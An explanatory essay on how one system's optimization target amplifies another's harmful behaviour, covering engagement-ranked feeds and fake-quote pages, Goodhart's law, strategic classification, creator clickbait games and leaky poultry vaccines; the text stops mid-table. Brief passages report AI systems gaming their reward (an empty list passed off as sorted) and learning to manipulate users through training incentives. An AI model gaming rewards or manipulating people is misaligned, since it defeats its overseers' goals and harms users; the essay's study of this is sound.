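# Optimizers that amplify other optimizers: how one system's objective strengthens another's harmful behaviour

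## What it means for one optimizer to strengthen another

Some harms come from two systems that nobody designed to work together. One system distributes something valuable, such as reach, money or food, according to a measurable score. The other grows because it scores well, even though it works against the first system's purpose or the people who rely on it. This happens on social networks, in advertising and trading, in biology and, more recently, among AI systems that rank one another's output.

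Suppose a social media feed ranks posts by how many clicks it predicts they will get. A page operator who wants advertising money notices that invented political quotes get more clicks than real ones, so he posts invented quotes. The feed shows them to more people, the clicks bring in money, and he posts more.

Real pages like his include 365 Daily News, a Facebook page that Elmas describes in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*, a fact-check published by the Australian news agency AAP in October 2026. Facebook's transparency details show that people in Vietnam manage the page. It frequently posts fabricated quotes from Australian politicians and sends readers to a website full of ads. More than a dozen other foreign-run pages carry near-identical posts, and Indonesian users copy the text to make money from the same outrage.

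### Terms

An optimizer is any process, with or without a mind, that keeps or changes options to raise some measure. Examples include ranking algorithms, firms, trained language models and natural selection.

A system usually optimizes a proxy, a quantity it can measure, in place of what its designers or users want. Clicks, for example, are a proxy for interest. *Values Shape Optimizers Shape Values*, a 2022 conference abstract, gives the example of streaming and social platforms, which maximize time spent in the app as a proxy for entertaining people.

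The selecting system, which in the example is the feed, is the optimizer whose choices decide which others gain reach, money, food or copies. The exploiting system, which in the example is the page operator and his pages, is the optimizer that gains from those choices while working against the selecting system's purpose or its users.

Amplification occurs when the selecting system's objective increases the reach, number or intensity of the exploiting system's behaviours. If a false story would have spread just as far in a feed sorted by date, the ranking did not amplify it. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, prefer the term "attention allocation", partly because they find "amplification" ambiguous and partly because attention is finite. A feed has a limited number of slots, so showing one post more means showing others less. Any claim of amplification therefore needs a comparison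 with how the same posts would be shown to the same readers under a different rule.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into its best-known form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

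A proxy is useful because, in ordinary conditions, it rises and falls with the goal. Interesting posts, for example, tend to get more clicks than dull ones. But a system that searches for the highest scores will also select whatever scores high for reasons unrelated to the goal, and those reasons can have more influence on the result as the system searches harder.

The harm depends on the gap between proxy and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies what happens when an optimizer keeps only the top fraction of options by proxy score and that fraction shrinks towards zero. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme gaps between proxy and goal, strong optimization stays useful, a case the paper calls benign Goodhart. As the gap's distribution gets a heavier tail, meaning extreme gaps become more common, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top options falls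 to zero and further optimization achieves nothing. If the tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative, and further optimization of the proxy lowers the goal.

Some earlier work assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence between the two does not change the nature of the effect when neither has a heavy tail. They also give an example of over-optimization in which only the discrepancy has a heavy tail.

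An exploiting system creates the discrepancy on purpose. The page operator earns his living by producing posts that get far more clicks than their value to anyone would justify, so he has a strong incentive to look for extreme cases. A proxy will probably fail sooner with people like him around than it would if the errors were only noise.

### The loop

The interaction runs in four steps.

1. The selecting system scores the available options on its proxy.
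2. High scorers receive more reach, money or copies.
3. The exploiting behaviour grows, by selection or by adaptation.
4. The changed population becomes the selecting system's next input, and the scoring starts again.

On Facebook, the second step can happen through reach or through payment. Cinque (2026), in *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*, points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, has separate rules for what may stay online, how widely it spreads and whether it earns money, so a post can pass one test and fail another. Broadly, creators in the payment scheme earn more when their posts get more engagement (clicks, replies, shares, viewing time), and Facebook paid creators nearly US$3 billion in 2025. A post that attracts a lot of engagement can therefore gain reach from one system and money from the other, and either could keep the loop going.

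The third step contains two processes, selection and adaptation. In selection, some existing behaviours become more common because they score better, while no individual changes. For example, a hundred page operators might each have one fixed style. If those whose style happens to enrage people earn enough to carry on and the rest give up, the average page gets angrier even though no operator has changed. In adaptation, individuals change their own behaviour in response to what the selecting system rewards.

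*The Pin of Shame* (2025) reports interviews with content creators who shame commenters by pinning their inappropriate comments where everyone will see them. The creators often said they expected the recommendation algorithm to favour the resulting controversy. The paper calls this a folk theory and does not vouch for it, but its accuracy hardly matters for the loop, since a belief about what the ranking rewards is enough to make people adapt what they post. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes more methodical producers, who study what a video platform's algorithm rewards and build content around the metrics of its trial viewings.

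In practice, selection and adaptation mix because people copy what works. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, found that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI-generated spam, which they were learning to make from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram. Each creator adapts, but in the feed this looks like one successful trick multiplying. The difference still matters because selection can only multiply existing variants, while adaptation produces new ones.

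For the fourth step, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models the recommender, the users and the creators as three coupled dynamical systems. Creators shift towards formats and topics they know draw high engagement, which changes the pool the recommender chooses from. *After One-Click Video* uses a toy model in which new content grows threefold and, on a pessimistic assumption, all the added mass-produced material barely meets the threshold in trial viewings. Good content then makes up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool.

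Readers' opinions can change too. In simulations from *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), the setting that maximized engagement also produced a "hyper-polarised and radicalised population", while settings that kept recommendations close to people's initial opinions left those opinions largely unchanged. People radicalised in this way would presumably click on different things than they did before.

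### A worked example

Suppose manipulative posts earn 6 clicks per 100 views and honest posts earn 4. Each round, the feed shares out exposure in proportion to the clicks of the round before. If *p* is the manipulative share of exposure, the next round's share is

*p*′ = 6*p* / (6*p* + 4(1 − *p*)).

The odds, *p* to 1 − *p*, are easier to follow because they multiply by 6/4 = 1.5 every round. If the initial share is 10%, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 7.6 to 9 after five rounds and about 57.7 to 9 after ten.

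The last column of the table adds the assumption that an honest view is worth +1 to the reader and a manipulative view −1.

| Rounds completed | Manipulative share of exposure | Clicks per 100 views | Average value of a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4.2 | +0.80 |
| 5 | 46% | 4.9 | +0.08 |
| 10 | 86.5% | 5.7 | −0.73 |

The feed's own dashboard shows clicks rising by more than a third. Whatever the starting click rates, this rule raises their average each round by their variance divided by their mean (in the first round, 0.36 / 4.2, or about 0.09). A variance is never negative, so the average can't fall, however the posts affect readers.

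*Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) likewise argues that engagement on a real dashboard may rise because a platform has become more relevant, or because conflict, sensationalism and manipulation have increased, and that the number looks the same either way. In its benchmark, a policy that optimized engagement alone performed poorly. The paper advises managers to read engagement alongside other indicators, such as the moderation burden and the volume of appeals.

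The loop in this example needs three conditions. First, the proxy must differ from the goal in a way that favours the exploiting behaviour. If both kinds of post earned 5 clicks, the manipulative share would stay at 10%. Second, participants must vary in what they do, because a manipulative share of zero stays at zero until somebody tries a manipulative post. Third, the reward must make the behaviour spread. If the feed gave every post the same exposure regardless of clicks, the extra clicks would not raise the manipulative share.

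The table shows the effect of selection alone, since no post or operator changes. Adaptation would speed up the shift. If the operators learned to write posts that earn 8 clicks per 100 views, the odds would double each round and manipulative posts would have 78% of exposure after five rounds. More aggressive ranking would also speed it up. With the original click rates, a feed that weighted each post by the square of its click rate would multiply the odds by 2.25 each round and reach the ten-round mix in five.

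In a real feed, click rates change over time. Readers may grow wary of invented quotes, or leave, and platforms remove some of the worst pages. If the two click rates became equal, the manipulative share would stop growing. The example shows the direction of the pressure but doesn't predict the manipulative share a real feed would end up with.

### Collusion, direct attack and reward gaming

Collusion is one of three other failures that look similar from outside, but it requires the parties to coordinate. A Facebook employee who boosted the Vietnamese pages for a cut of the ad money would be colluding. The loop needs no contact between the two sides. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) models failures of this general type with agents that each optimize their own metric without explicit coordination. One of the five failure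 modes it lists is exploiting a rival's known weaknesses.

In a direct attack, one party breaks into the other's system. Manheim calls this goal co-option, and his examples include an opponent who rewrites the victim's reward function or intercepts its output. In the loop, the ranking code runs as its engineers wrote it, so there is no intrusion to detect and no security hole to patch. Fake clicks from bots are a borderline case because they leave the code untouched but feed it false counts.

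A single optimizer can also game its own reward. Manheim repeats a well-known example in which a program had to produce a sorted list and returned an empty one, which technically counts as sorted. The loop requires two optimizers. The selecting system may do its narrow job of predicting clicks very accurately while someone else exploits the difference between what readers click on and what they want.

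Neither optimizer has to intend the harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. It has intent, on their definition, only if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves its objective. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, but they think training incentives would cause a significant part of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice. This manipulation can arise even if the designers don't intend it.

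The people who exploit the ranking often have no political aim either. DW Innovation (2026) quotes Adira, an Indonesian meme worker whom The Guardian had interviewed about making money from outrage on Facebook, as saying "We are just seeking dollars". Adira added that "The Pauline group has great dollars", apparently meaning groups that support the Australian politician Pauline Hanson. *Hate for profit*, a 2025 analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, found 128 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka that spread anti-migrant posts aimed at the United Kingdom. They had more than 1.6 million followers, and the motive seemed to be purely commercial. Others, such as state-backed troll farms, do have political motives, and the ranking treats their clicks the same way.

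### The optimization stack

So far the feed has counted as one optimizer. Ovadya and Thorburn break it into what they call an optimization stack, with four levels. From the top down:

1. **System design.** People decide what the system should predict, how much each prediction should count and which data to collect. They often settle such choices with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results on some metric.
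2. **Accuracy optimization.** A learning process adjusts the predictive models until they match observed behaviour more closely.
3. **Value optimization.** For each user, the system combines its predictions into a score, for example a weighted sum of the expected likes, comments and shares, and fills the feed with the highest scorers.
4. **Individual strategy.** The people who make and read the content adjust their own behaviour to get what they want.

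The page operator works at the fourth level, but he also affects the levels above. His invented quote gets a high score and a good slot. Clicks on it go into the training data, and the models get better at predicting who will click on invented quotes. If the next A/B test compares designs by clicks, a design that shows more of his posts has an advantage. Throughout this process, results at every level can improve by that level's own measure.

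Ovadya and Thorburn note that "accuracy" at the second level means accuracy against measurable outcomes, which are themselves proxies. A more accurate click model is better at finding the readers who will fall for a given trick. Improving the prediction without changing the target could therefore make the loop run faster, even though this level looks the safest.

Stacks can also feed into one another. The reader is an allocator too, choosing what to look at from what the feed shows. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a recommender that selects the content engineers use to fine-tune, or further train, a language model, so whatever the recommender's proxy favours goes into the model's training.

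## How creators and adversaries adapt to a known metric

The page operator never sees the code that ranks his posts, but he knows that clicks count and can act on that. Most formal models of his situation start with one party committing to a rule and others learning enough about it to respond.

### Five failures among several optimizers

Manheim describes five ways in which an optimizer can end up harming its own goal because of what other optimizers do.

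Accidental steering happens when several agents together push a system further than at least one of them expected. In overfishing, each fleet sees only the fish in its own region, and catches that would do little damage separately can together collapse the stock, which then recovers very slowly. Runaway pricing bots are another example.

Coordination failure happens when agents with compatible goals still clash. For example, researchers who would all benefit from one another's work compete for the same grants, and the effort they put into applications leaves less for research, sometimes so much less that they all end up worse off.

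Overfishing and the grant race are not amplification, because no one in either grows by working against a system that rewards them. The grant race could become amplification if the funder's scoring came to favour people who write excellent applications but do poor research.

In adversarial optimization, an opponent knows how the victim makes its choices and acts so that those choices serve the opponent. Manheim gives the example of the energy company Enron. Some electricity markets set output and prices with an optimization program whose criteria are public, so an owner of power plants or lines can time maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did. The market's optimizer amplifies this behaviour by making it profitable, which gives the owner a reason to repeat it.

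An adversary can feed a victim false evidence (input spoofing) or hide true evidence from it (input filtering). A seller, for example, can post fake reviews or discourage the customers most likely to complain from leaving any. This counts as amplification if the victim's choices help the adversary do more of it, as when fake reviews lift a product in a ranking and the extra sales pay for more fake reviews. A saboteur who only wants to make the victim's model worse gains no reach or money from the victim's choices, so the sabotage isn't amplified.

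Goal co-option, described earlier, is not amplification. In one demonstration that Manheim cites, changing a limited number of training labels made a classifier much less accurate.

In earlier work, Manheim and Garrabrant used the term adversarial Goodhart for cases where an opponent exploits a victim's known metric. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the other three variants from that work. Regressional Goodhart comes from the gap between proxy and goal, extremal Goodhart from a change in the relationship between them at extreme values, and causal Goodhart from acting on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal. Unlike adversarial Goodhart, which requires a second party, these three can all occur with a single optimizer.

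### Adversarial Goodhart in eight states

Manheim's simplest model of this is "adversarial optimization theft". The victim wants *G*<sub>V</sub> but its metric also counts an irrelevant quirk, *X*. The opponent wants *G*<sub>O</sub>. After seeing the victim's metric, the opponent chooses a metric of its own:

*M*<sub>V</sub> = *G*<sub>V</sub> + *X*

*M*<sub>O</sub> = *G*<sub>O</sub> × *X*

For example, let *G*<sub>V</sub> be 1 if a post interests its readers, *G*<sub>O</sub> be 1 if it links to the operator's ad-filled website, and *X* be +1 for an inflammatory headline and −1 for a plain one. Suppose the eight resulting kinds of post are equally common.

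| *G*<sub>V</sub> | *G*<sub>O</sub> | *X* | *M*<sub>V</sub> | *M*<sub>O</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | 1 |

Across all eight rows, *G*<sub>O</sub> and *M*<sub>O</sub> are uncorrelated, because *M*<sub>O</sub> averages 0 whether *G*<sub>O</sub> is 0 or 1. *M*<sub>O</sub> is always 0 when *G*<sub>O</sub> is 0, and is −1 half the time and +1 the other half when *G*<sub>O</sub> is 1.

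Suppose the victim keeps only posts that score at least 1 on *M*<sub>V</sub>, which are the bottom four rows. *X* is +1 in all of them, so *M*<sub>O</sub> equals *G*<sub>O</sub> and the two are perfectly correlated. Because of the victim's filter, a metric that was useless to the opponent now measures exactly what the opponent wants.

The difference appears when the opponent selects only weakly, for example by dropping the posts where *M*<sub>O</sub> is −1. In the full set, this lowers the share of posts with his link from a half to a third. The victim's filter removes all the posts where *M*<sub>O</sub> is −1, and among those that remain, any preference for a higher *M*<sub>O</sub> raises the share. Manheim calls the opponent's choice of metric "purely parasitic" because the metric is a poor guide to the opponent's goal unless the victim is also selecting.

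The opponent can benefit whether or not the victim does. This filter doesn't help the victim, because half the posts interest readers both before and after it. A stricter filter that keeps only scores of 2 would give the victim exactly what it wants, and *M*<sub>O</sub> would still equal *G*<sub>O</sub>.

The zero correlation depends on *X* averaging zero. Manheim states it for a normal distribution with any mean, but if headlines were inflammatory on average, *G*<sub>O</sub> and *M*<sub>O</sub> would correlate before any filtering. The example also leaves out the resources the opponent would need to act.

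### Strategic classification

Strategic classification models people who change what they show a classifier to get a better decision, and the money or effort this takes is central to the model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

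The model has two players. Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, whose true features are *x*, then presents whichever features *y* give the best result after costs:

Δ(*x*) = argmax<sub>*y*</sub> [ *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*) ]

Here *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of changing *x* into *y*. Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it changes its features only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants its decisions on the altered features to match the correct decisions on the original ones.

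Suppose each extra book costs 0.04 and the school wants families that started with at least 101 books. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in. If the school sets the bar at 101, families that started with 52 to 100 books will buy enough to get in too. A bar of 150 produces the intended intake, but families that started with 101 to 149 books must buy books they won't read to get a place they should have had anyway.

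Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a simple structure, as in the book example, where the cost is the price of the extra books. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, no efficient algorithm finds even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that small changes can't improve. A designer who knows exactly how people will respond may still be unable to compute the best rule.

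Hardt and colleagues tested their method on real review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador, but modelled the gaming. Their method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of spammers' costs was wrong.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built an app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones and paid them for looking like a particular type of person. One message offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the user was a high earner. The researchers also paid people to change single behaviours, to learn how hard each one was to change. Outgoing texts and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls.

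Björkegren and colleagues found that the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average when participants received details of the decision rule. The drop was about 8% for models that took into account how difficult manipulation was. They also cite a case from Colombia, where officials learned the formula for welfare eligibility and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

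People can often guess what a secret rule rewards, and language models may now help them, which weakens the usual defence of keeping the rule secret. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including loans, hiring and law school admission. The applicants asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 where to direct their effort, without seeing the decision rule. On average, their scores rose about as much as those of the ideal strategists in the paper's theoretical model, who knew something about the rule. With GPT-5, they did better than the ideal strategists in two settings. These results probably overstate how well such advice would work against an obscure ranking formula, because it is easy to guess that a lender cares about income and debt.

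Some of the effort in these simulations went into features that actually make someone a better candidate, such as education. People can respond strategically to a rule by improving as well as by gaming it, and which one the rule encourages depends on how much effort each takes.

### Performative prediction

The other standard defence is to retrain the model as people adapt. Perdomo and others study this as performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

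Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write 𝒟(θ) for the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

PR(θ) = E<sub>*Z*∼𝒟(θ)</sub> ℓ(*Z*; θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes the population it is applied to, whereas in ordinary machine learning the data would not depend on θ. Strategic classification is a special case in which 𝒟(θ) comes from people's best responses. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction in general assumes only that people's behaviour shifts smoothly as the model changes, without modelling what they want.

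A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced would give the same model back. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one numerical version, a forecaster who ignored the feedback would announce a 70% chance of heads for one kind of coin, and the announcement would push the true chance to 74%. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast matches the true chance. Announcing about 83% gives the lowest average error, even though the true chance is then only about 77%, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

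A stable click model correctly predicts clicks on the posts its own ranking has encouraged people to write, even if readers dislike most of those posts. Minimizing performative risk would also create an incentive to make readers more predictable.

Retraining a model as people adapt to it doesn't always reach a stable result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges when the loss function is well behaved and the population reacts only weakly to the model, but that it can fail to converge if any of their conditions isn't met. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, periodic retraining against people who game the rule converged slowly or not at all.

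*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) covers stronger feedback, using predicted watch time as its example. Part of a video's actual watch time comes from a stable signal *s*, perhaps the video's quality, that doesn't depend on the model. The rest comes from promotion. Since the platform promotes videos with high predictions, this part equals β times the watch time predicted last round. If β is below 1, plain retraining converges to *s*/(1 − β). If β is larger, a penalty on large predictions can still make retraining converge, and when β is the same for every video, the result is proportional to *s*.

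This helps a platform whose stable signal is quality, but the mathematics doesn't require the signal to be quality. The appeal of an invented quote might be just as independent of the model. Videos can also differ in how they respond to promotion, a case Hardt covers. Two videos that would each earn one minute without promotion have predictions of two minutes and five minutes if their values of β are 0.5 and 0.8. A creator who found a format with a higher β would get a lasting advantage without making a better video.

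### The creator game

In strategic classification, accepting one applicant doesn't prevent another from being accepted. A feed has limited slots, so creators also have to respond to one another. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a contest in which each piece of content has two dimensions and can be high in both. Quality, *q*, is effort that benefits users, such as fact-checking. Gaming, *g*, is effort that raises engagement but makes users worse off, such as writing a sensational headline.

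The model assumes the following about each party.

- Creators pay for quality. Gaming is either free or costs something, and producing a post with neither costs nothing.
- Users gain utility from quality and lose it from gaming, though some tolerate gaming better than others. Doing something else is worth 0 to them.
- Engagement rises with both quality and gaming, and a creator gets more engagement per unit of cost from gaming.

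The game has four stages.

1. All creators choose the quality and gaming of one piece of content at the same time.
2. A user arrives, whose tolerance for gaming is random.
3. The platform sets aside anything that would give this user negative utility and recommends whatever has the highest engagement score among the rest. It breaks ties at random.
4. The user consumes the recommendation if its utility is at least zero.

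A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends his content and pays the production cost either way. Immorlica and colleagues look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all creators choose at random from the same distribution and none could do better by changing strategy alone. The choice has to be random because, if everyone were known to produce the same post, one creator could add slightly more quality or gaming and win every time.

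### Two creators and almost free gaming

Suppose there are two creators and one type of user, and each post has some quality effort *q* and some gaming tricks *g*. The user's utility is *a* + *q* − *g*, where *a* is positive and is the value of a post with neither. Engagement is *q* + *g*. The creator's cost is *q* plus a charge for gaming so small that it only discourages pointless tricks.

Whatever quality a creator has chosen, he can raise his engagement with almost no effort by gaming more. But the platform drops the post if the user's utility falls below zero, so he games just enough to bring it to zero, which means setting *g* = *a* + *q*.

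Engagement is then *a* + 2*q*, so the post with higher quality wins. It wins because higher quality lets the creator add more tricks before the user leaves, not because it pleases the user more.

Each creator must still choose a quality. Suppose the rival picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A post of quality *q* in that range wins with probability *q* and costs *q*, so its expected profit is zero. A post of quality above 1 loses money. If both creators choose quality this way, neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

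The user's utility is *a* + *q* − (*a* + *q*) = 0, however good the winning post is.

Under random recommendation, each creator wins half the time whatever he does. Neither spends anything on quality or gaming, and the user gets *a*. If the platform could rank by quality alone, creators would compete just as hard on quality and have no reason to game. With *a* = 0.5, the averages for the content users see are:

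| Platform's rule | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by engagement | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Rank by quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| Recommend at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Creators here produce content of the same quality under engagement ranking as under quality ranking, but under engagement ranking they also add just enough tricks to cancel the content's whole value to the user. Competition brings the creators' expected profit to zero, while the platform gains the engagement.

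Making gaming more expensive can reduce quality as well as gaming. If a unit of gaming costs half as much as a unit of quality, the average quality of what users see falls from 0.67 to about 0.28, and average gaming falls from 1.17 to about 0.77. Quality falls because no creator will spend more than the prize, which is worth 1, and money now spent on gaming can't go into quality. The user's utility rises to 0.01, still far below the 0.50 from random recommendation.

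### The general results

Immorlica and colleagues prove several such results for more general versions of the game. Many of these results hold only if all users have the same tolerance for gaming.

If all users are identical and gaming takes resources, then of any two posts that can appear in equilibrium, the one with more gaming has at least as much quality. This is because quality has to make up for the tricks, as in the worked case. With several types of user, the pattern holds among creators who target the same type, but not necessarily across all content.

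They checked the prediction against survey data from 1,730 people who had rated tweets from their personalized and chronological Twitter feeds. They used the anger readers saw in a tweet as a measure of gaming and its number of favourites as a measure of quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the personalized feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For political tweets, it was 0.09 in the personalized feeds and 0.14 in the chronological ones, while for non-political tweets it was 0.05 and practically zero, respectively.

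This is weak support. Favourites are a form of engagement, so the same correlations would appear if anger attracted favourites regardless of quality. The correlations are also small, which the paper attributes partly to different people rating anger differently.

In a linear version of the game with identical users and any number of creators, the average quality users consume falls as gaming takes more effort, and ranking by engagement matches ranking by quality only when gaming takes no effort. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might raise quality by publishing their metrics, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them.

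In Kenya, revealing the rule made the predictions worse. The two findings are compatible because the classifier there was built to detect facts such as income, which nobody could improve by using a phone differently. Creators can improve the quality of their content, and in the model users reject content that has tricks but lacks quality. The argument for transparency depends on users doing this. The argument also covers only quality, and in the worked case users were no better off when gaming took no effort.

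Differences among users further weaken the case for engagement ranking. When there are *N* types of user whose tolerance for gaming differs enough, each creator has to target one type and can expect to win only a small part of the audience, so each invests less in quality. In some cases, the average quality consumed is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking, even though gaming requires no investment.

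In such divided markets, ranking by engagement can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this happens when there are enough suitably spaced user types. On a fixed set of posts, ranking by engagement always produces the most engagement, but creators make different posts under each rule. The reversal can't occur when all users are identical.

A short A/B test might not reveal how creators' adaptation will change a design's effects, because it compares designs while creators are still making content for the old one. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) reports a new thumbnail format that showed no significant effect in tests before launch. Metrics then improved after launch in both phases of the rollout. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the format, though the recommender may also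 have learned to favour content that looked good in it. The same kind of test could also miss a change for the worse.

Engagement ranking gives users strictly lower welfare than random recommendation if users are identical and the baseline utility is positive. If the baseline is zero or negative, user welfare is zero under both rules. With two types of user, either rule can be better for users, depending on how far apart the types are.

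Competition alone doesn't cause these losses. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) finds that competition among creators serves users well when creators' rewards match the utility users get from the content and the platform offers enough choices. When rewards don't match user utility, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

### Where the model's assumptions matter

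Unlike creators in the game, who act once, real creators post repeatedly while the platform learns about them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies this repeated setting without gaming. Good work improves a creator's chances of being recommended only after the platform has updated its estimates. Standard learning algorithms make smaller updates over time, so each good post matters less, and creators who discount the future stop trying.

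Their upper bound on effort shows how fast this can happen. If producers value each round half as much as the one before, their costs rise with the square of effort, and the learning rate is 1/√*t* in round *t*, then effort can be at most about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The one-shot game may therefore overestimate quality. The bound applies to particular algorithms, though, and Hu and colleagues design others that keep effort up by punishing poor content.

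User utility is zero in the worked case, and can't be lower, because the model also assumes that users can judge a post before they consume it and so never regret one. Clickbait violates this assumption because people discover how bad it is only after they click. Some content also holds people after they have stopped enjoying it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) calls such content "moreish" and shows that maximizing engagement is nearly optimal for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When those conditions fail, real users could end up worse off than if they had never opened the app.

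Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, drop the assumption that value is visible in advance. Sellers choose how clickable to make their listings, and the platform observes an item's value only after a click. The platform benefits from clicks but loses when a listing makes an item look better than it is.

Sellers still have reason to exaggerate when the platform knows every item's true value. If the platform always recommends the best item, that item's seller has nothing to lose by exaggerating as much as possible. With one of the paper's utility functions and a best item worth 0.8, the platform does best at a click rate of 0.88, which gives it 0.67 per round. The seller chooses a rate of 1, and the platform gets 0.60. A platform that also knows the click rates and picks the best combination of value and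 click rate still does badly, because the top seller can exaggerate until his listing is only just better than the runner-up's. Kleine Buening and colleagues get sellers to behave better by threatening to drop those whose click rates are too far from what their items justify.

The platform in the creator game likewise knows each user's utility, but uses it only to remove posts with negative utility. If it ranked posts by utility instead, creators in the worked case would stop gaming and the user would get a utility of 1.17. Immorlica and colleagues note that a platform may not need to know users' utility, since a model that predicts clicks could replace the test for negative utility. That works only to the extent that people click on things they will be glad to have seen.

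The game also assumes that creators fully know what users like. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) instead treats creators' limited knowledge as the main problem, because they know far less about demand than platforms do and so make the wrong things. In a three-week live test on a large short-video platform, its approach significantly increased engagement and content diversity. Better-informed creators may well have made videos that people wanted more, but the rise in engagement alone can't establish that.

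## Pathogens, weeds and nest parasites shaped by another's selection

Creators in these models need some idea of what the platform rewards, but selection alone can adapt viruses and weeds to someone else's rule. Biologists have studied several such cases, some with control groups that would be hard to arrange on a social network.

| Case | Selecting system | Proxy | What the proxy misses | Exploiting system |
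|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marek's disease | Poultry vaccination | Survival of vaccinated birds | Whether they still spread the virus | Highly lethal virus strains |
| Crop mimicry | Farmers who weed by eye | Looking like the crop | Whether the plant is the crop | Weeds |
| Nest parasitism | Parent birds sharing out food | Begging | Whose chick is begging | Cuckoo and cowbird chicks |

### Marek's disease and leaky vaccines

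Marek's disease is a viral infection of chickens. Birds catch it by breathing in feather dust from infected birds, and they stay infectious for life. Until the 1950s, the strains on poultry farms mostly caused mild paralysis and killed few birds, but some of today's strains kill every unvaccinated bird they infect.

Farmers have vaccinated against the disease since 1970. The vaccines are leaky, meaning they protect a bird from illness and death but don't stop it from catching the virus and passing it on.

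A strain that kills its host within days ordinarily has little time to spread. A leaky vaccine removes most of this disadvantage by keeping the host alive. If lethal strains also shed more virus per day, they can then outcompete milder ones.

### A formula for the best virulence

Let *v* be a strain's virulence, the rate at which it kills unvaccinated birds. Suppose a more virulent strain spreads faster, with diminishing returns, so that its transmission rate is *b*√*v*. An infection ends when the virus kills the bird or, at rate *d*, for other reasons such as slaughter. If the vaccine reduces the death rate from the virus by a fraction *r*, infections in vaccinated birds end at rate *d* + (1 − *r*)*v* and last 1/(*d* + (1 − *r*)*v*) on average.

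The strain's fitness, meaning the number of new infections each infected bird causes, is proportional to the transmission rate times the duration:

*W*(*v*) = *b*√*v* / (*d* + (1 − *r*)*v*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *d* + (1 − *r*)*v* = 2(1 − *r*)*v*, so the best virulence for the virus is

*v*\* = *d* / (1 − *r*).

With no vaccine, *v*\* = *d*. A vaccine that removes 80% of the mortality raises *v*\* to 5*d*. The table compares strains at these two values, with fitness in units of *b*/√*d*.

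| | Mild strain (*v* = *d*) | Virulent strain (*v* = 5*d*) |
|---|---|---|
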